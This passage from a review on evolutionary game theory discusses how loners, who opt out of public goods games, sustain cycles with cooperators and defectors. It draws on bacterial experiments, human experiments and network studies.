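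Slow players probably stabilise the population because they keep a strategy after faster players have abandoned it. Each strategy therefore peaks at different times in the two groups, and the swings partly cancel out. Masuda proved a version of this result for a rock-paper-scissors game in which wins and losses are equal and players adapt at one of two rates. If the rates differ at all, small oscillations die down and the three strategies return to equal shares.

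Slow adaptation doesn't necessarily make a player worse off. If one strategy always wins, fast players gain by switching to it early. But in a cyclic game the best strategy keeps changing, so players who quickly copy the current winner may soon be using a losing strategy.

Unequal speeds failed to stabilise several other cyclic games that Masuda simulated with 200 to 1,000 players. Masuda suspects that the cycles in those games were too lopsided, with one strategy close to extinction for long periods. Differences in speed don't change the equilibrium shares, so they can't make a rare strategy more common at equilibrium. This could limit their effect in networks where cooperators are nearly extinct for long periods.

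## Evidence from bacteria and human groups

Experiments with bacteria and with people support the theory's claims that loners can displace defectors and that the three strategies can follow one another in a cycle. But these experiments used well-mixed populations, so they can't show whether loners spread across a lattice or network as the simulations predict.

### A bacterial loner

*Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity* (Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues, 2016) implements the voluntary public goods game with three strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The public good is pyoverdine, a molecule that cells release to collect the iron they need to grow. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can take up the iron-loaded molecule, even if it made none itself.

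The cooperators were a standard laboratory strain that makes pyoverdine. The defectors were mutants of it that make none but can use what the cooperators release. The loners were a natural strain with its own, less efficient type of pyoverdine. The loners can't use the cooperators' type, and the other two strains can't use the loners' type. Inglis and colleagues tested six natural strains, and only this one both beat the defectors and lost to the cooperators.

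When each strain grew alone for a day in iron-poor medium, the cooperators reached an optical density (a measure of how many cells are in a culture) of 0.60, the loners 0.46 and the defectors 0.04. This order matches the game, in which a loner must earn more than players in a group of defectors but less than players in a group of cooperators. The strains also displaced one another as predicted when they competed in pairs. The table gives the winner's relative fitness, the factor by which the ratio of winners to losers grew in one day.

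| Winner | Loser | Relative fitness | Winner's share after a day, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Loners | 1.60 | 62% |
| Loners | Defectors | 1.24 | 55% |
| Defectors | Cooperators | 2.6 | 72% |

These differences depended on pyoverdine. In iron-rich medium, where no strain makes it, the loners outgrew the cooperators and defectors by similar factors, about 1.7 and 1.6.

For the longer experiments, Inglis and colleagues put equal amounts of the strains into iron-poor medium, shook the cultures continuously and moved a sample to fresh medium every day. In pairs, cooperators displaced loners and loners displaced defectors within five days, or about 25 generations. Defectors took longer to displace cooperators, partly because new defectors arose from the cooperators by mutation. By day 10, old and new defectors together had displaced the cooperators in 11 of 12 cultures.

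When grown together, all three strains survived for ten days in each of 12 cultures, and their shares shifted in the order that cyclic dominance predicts. The original cooperators were about six times as common as in the cultures without loners.

Mutation also produced bacteria that used the loners' pyoverdine without making any. These mutants outcompeted the loners but lost to cooperators, with the ratio of mutants to cooperators falling tenfold in a day. When Inglis and colleagues added the mutants to the other three strains, the mutants disappeared from three of six cultures within five days, and the original strains kept cycling.

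The experiment lasted ten days, or about 50 generations, which is too short to show whether the cycles would continue or eventually eliminate a strain. Inglis and colleagues kept it short because the bacteria adapt quickly to laboratory conditions, and this adaptation could have distorted the results.

None of the three-strain cultures ended with only loners. Inglis and colleagues say this could happen in nature if a "superior loner" evolved that outcompeted both other strains. In the game's terms, its income σ would exceed r − 1, the payoff from mutual cooperation, but the voluntary game rules this out.

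### How loners could help in a shaken culture

Inglis and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the bacteria. If cells share all their pyoverdine with a small group of neighbours, the model has almost the same payoffs as the voluntary public goods game. The measured costs and benefits then correspond to r ≈ 5.1 and σ ≈ 2.8, so defectors do better than cooperators in groups of six or more.

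In this model, unlike the standard game, a solitary cooperator among loners can use its own pyoverdine, so it earns r − 1 instead of σ and can spread without first meeting another cooperator. A population of bacterial loners should therefore be easier to displace than the theory for human players suggests.

In the model, as in the standard game, loners help cooperators by taking places in the group that defectors would otherwise occupy. This works only if pyoverdine stays close to the cell that made it, which is surprising in a shaken culture. Inglis and colleagues suggest that the cells were so densely packed that the molecules didn't travel far, or that turbulence kept small patches of neighbours together. They didn't test either explanation, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the cycle than for its proposed cause.

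### Students who could stay out

In *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (2003), Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski tested the cycle with 280 biology students in 20 groups of 14. Semmann's doctoral thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), gives a full account.

In each round, a computer picked six of the 14 students. Each could stay out and receive €1.25, or join and then contribute either €1.25 or nothing. The computer multiplied the pot by 3.6 and divided it among those who had joined. Anyone who joined alone received the loner's €1.25. The game therefore had r = 3.6, N = 6 and σ = 1. Students chose anonymously and decided whether to contribute before they knew how many others had joined.

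For the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented decisions in which one strategy was much more common than the others. In round eight, the students' real choices followed the predicted pattern. Those who had seen mostly defectors tended to stay out, those who had seen mostly loners tended to contribute, and those who had seen mostly cooperators tended to defect.

The screen showed the real decisions for the remaining 50 rounds. When the most common strategy changed from one round to the next, it changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite direction. This is good evidence of a cycle, because students choosing at random with fixed probabilities would have produced changes in both directions equally often.

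The averages were close to the equilibrium of the equations for a well-mixed population, but students stayed out less often than predicted.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Players who stayed out | 42% | 33% |
| Participants who contributed | 38% | 43% |
| Average payoff of defectors | €1.25 | €1.46 |
| Average payoff of cooperators | €1.25 | €1.32 |

About 30% of all choices in the last 30 rounds were contributions, with no sign of the collapse that is common in compulsory games. But Semmann compared this level with earlier experiments, not with a control group that had to take part. Students earned only slightly more than they would have if they had all stayed out, while full cooperation would have paid each of them €3.25 a round.

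The students could choose any strategy at any time, even one that nobody else was using, so loners could not take over permanently in this experiment. A permanent takeover requires players who only copy one another. Bacteria are closer to the models in this respect, because a strain that dies out can return only through mutation or by arriving from outside.

### When leaving doesn't shrink the group

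Loners in the public goods game help cooperators by making groups smaller. In *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration*, Mori, Hanaki and Kameda (2024) found that an option to leave can help even when groups stay the same size.

Their 191 participants played in groups of five and started each game with 10 points. If enough members gave up their 10 points, everyone received 30. Otherwise the contributions were lost. The game required two, four or five contributors. In half of the games, participants could instead leave for a guaranteed gain of 10 points. This resembles a loner's fixed income, but the researchers formed full groups of five from those who stayed, so leaving didn't make contributions more profitable for the others.

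The table compares games with and without the option. The cooperation rates are calculated from the participant numbers and success rates that Mori and colleagues report.

| Contributors needed | Contributed, no option to leave | Contributed, among those who stayed | Contributed, among everyone with the option | Groups that would succeed, without and with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 52% | about 68% | about 43% | 84%, 96% |
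| 4 | 71% | 93% | 48% | 54%, 96% |
| 5 | 79% | 100% | 70% | 30%, 100% |

The option to leave made groups much more successful, although fewer people contributed overall. Participants who expected little cooperation were the most likely to leave, and they were also the most likely to defect when they couldn't leave. Some of those who stayed became more optimistic about the others and switched from defecting to contributing. Average earnings, including those of the people who left, rose when a group needed four or five contributors but fell when it needed only two, because most of those groups would have succeeded without the option.

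These benefits depended on replacing the people who left. In a second experiment with 182 participants, groups needed four contributors to succeed, and those who left sometimes still took up places in a group without contributing. When half of them did so, the share of participants who left rose from 29% to 66%, and far fewer groups succeeded. This agrees with the models in which non-participants harm the public good.

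### More cooperation among fewer players

Two-player experiments show a similar contrast between the people who stay in the game and the population as a whole. Mori and colleagues describe an early experiment by Orbell and Dawes in which either player could call off a prisoner's dilemma. Both players then received a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, as ordinary loners do. Pairs who chose to play cooperated more often than pairs who had no choice. Hauk (1999) also found that people cooperated more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas when they could choose whether to play.

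Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game*, found that the option to exit generally reduced the two players' combined earnings. The same people played with and without the option, which makes the comparison more direct. According to Shen and colleagues, people mainly exited instead of defecting. Cooperation became more common among those who still played, but less common overall because so many people left.

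Leaving probably does more harm in these games because two players can't cooperate once either has left. In the main experiment by Mori and colleagues, by contrast, another willing participant filled the empty place.

In Shen and colleagues' simulations with exiters, a higher temptation to defect leads to more exiting and less cooperation, while a higher exit payoff mostly increases both, until exiters take over. A rise in the number of people staying out therefore doesn't by itself mean that cooperation is failing or recovering.

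### A network experiment without loners

Shi, Romić and colleagues (2020), in *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods*, placed 596 students on three kinds of network: a 7 by 7 lattice, a random network where everyone had four neighbours, and a random network where half the players had three neighbours and half had five. Each player belonged to several overlapping groups, as in the spatial public goods game.

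In each of 50 rounds, players decided whether to contribute five units, and the computer multiplied all contributions by four. In one version, the computer split each player's contribution equally among the player's groups, and about half the players contributed. In the other version, players chose how to divide their contribution among their groups, and more than 80% contributed from the first round. The type of network had little effect on the share who contributed.

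Shi and colleagues call contributing "participation", but players who declined still received a share of every pot in their neighbourhood. They were therefore defectors, not loners, and they had no fixed income. The experiment shows that people contribute more when they can choose where their money goes, but it doesn't test whether loners displace cooperators or defectors.

In simulations, replacing a lattice with a random graph can turn steady coexistence into a takeover by loners, and hubs in scale-free networks protect cooperators. But Shen and colleagues note that when people played the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a scale-free network did not raise cooperation above the level on a lattice. Neither experiment included loners, so the simulations could still be right about them, but results from simulated networks don't automatically apply to people.

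None of these experiments could show a boundary between loners and another strategy moving. Inglis and colleagues shook their bacteria, the students in Semmann's experiment played in randomly chosen groups, and the players on Shi and colleagues' networks couldn't become loners. A limited search of the literature found no direct observation of such a boundary. The claim that loners displace cooperators who touch defectors therefore rests on payoff calculations and simulations.

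Space can matter for this kind of cycle in other bacteria. Inglis and colleagues cite experiments by Kerr and colleagues with three strains, one that produces a toxin, one that resists it and one that is sensitive to it. The strains coexisted only if both the toxin and the cells stayed local. None of them was a loner, but growing the three pyoverdine strains on a solid surface might make the boundaries between them visible.

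### Do people copy better-paid neighbours?

The lattice models can apply to bacteria without imitation, because a strain that grows faster replaces its neighbours, much as a strategy with a higher payoff does in the simulations. For people, the models assume that players compare payoffs and imitate success, but the evidence for this is weak. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, note that earlier research had provided little to no evidence of such imitation in repeated games on networks.

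People can appear to imitate their neighbours even if they copy nobody. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, about 75% of players' actions matched the previous action of their highest-earning neighbour. But that neighbour had almost always defected, so players who defected for other reasons also appeared to be copying.

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* compares human play on a lattice of 13 by 13 players with simulations in which everyone copies the best-paid neighbour. Depending on the starting state, the simulations ended with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation, and never with the level observed among people.

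Players in Shi and colleagues' experiment were more likely to contribute if their neighbours had. When contributions were split equally among the groups, about 60% of players contributed if all four neighbours had done so in the previous round, compared with 30% to 40% if none had. Players who could direct their money gave more to groups that had recently paid them well. However, past returns explained only about 8% of the variation in their contributions, and following one's own returns is different from copying a richer neighbour.

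Semmann's students could see everyone's payoffs, so they might have copied the highest earners, or they might have worked out the best response to the choices they saw. The difference matters because best responses, unlike imitation, make the cycle die down in a well-mixed population.

Players may also judge a strategy by whether it earns as much as they hoped, without looking at anyone else's payoff. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* recommends experiments that vary what players can see, or record what they ask to see, to find out which rule they use. Grujić and Lenaerts do this by comparing a lattice game in which players can see payoffs with one in which they can't. If people imitate success, they should change strategy differently in the two versions.

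Small changes to the imitation rule can determine whether cooperators survive, as in the simulations of Cardinot and colleagues. People who don't rely on copying could change the process more fundamentally. A defector surrounded by defectors could stay out of the game without a loner to imitate, so loners could appear inside a domain of defectors as well as at its edge. Cooperators could return in the same way after everyone had stayed out. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, such spontaneous changes kept loners from taking over permanently.
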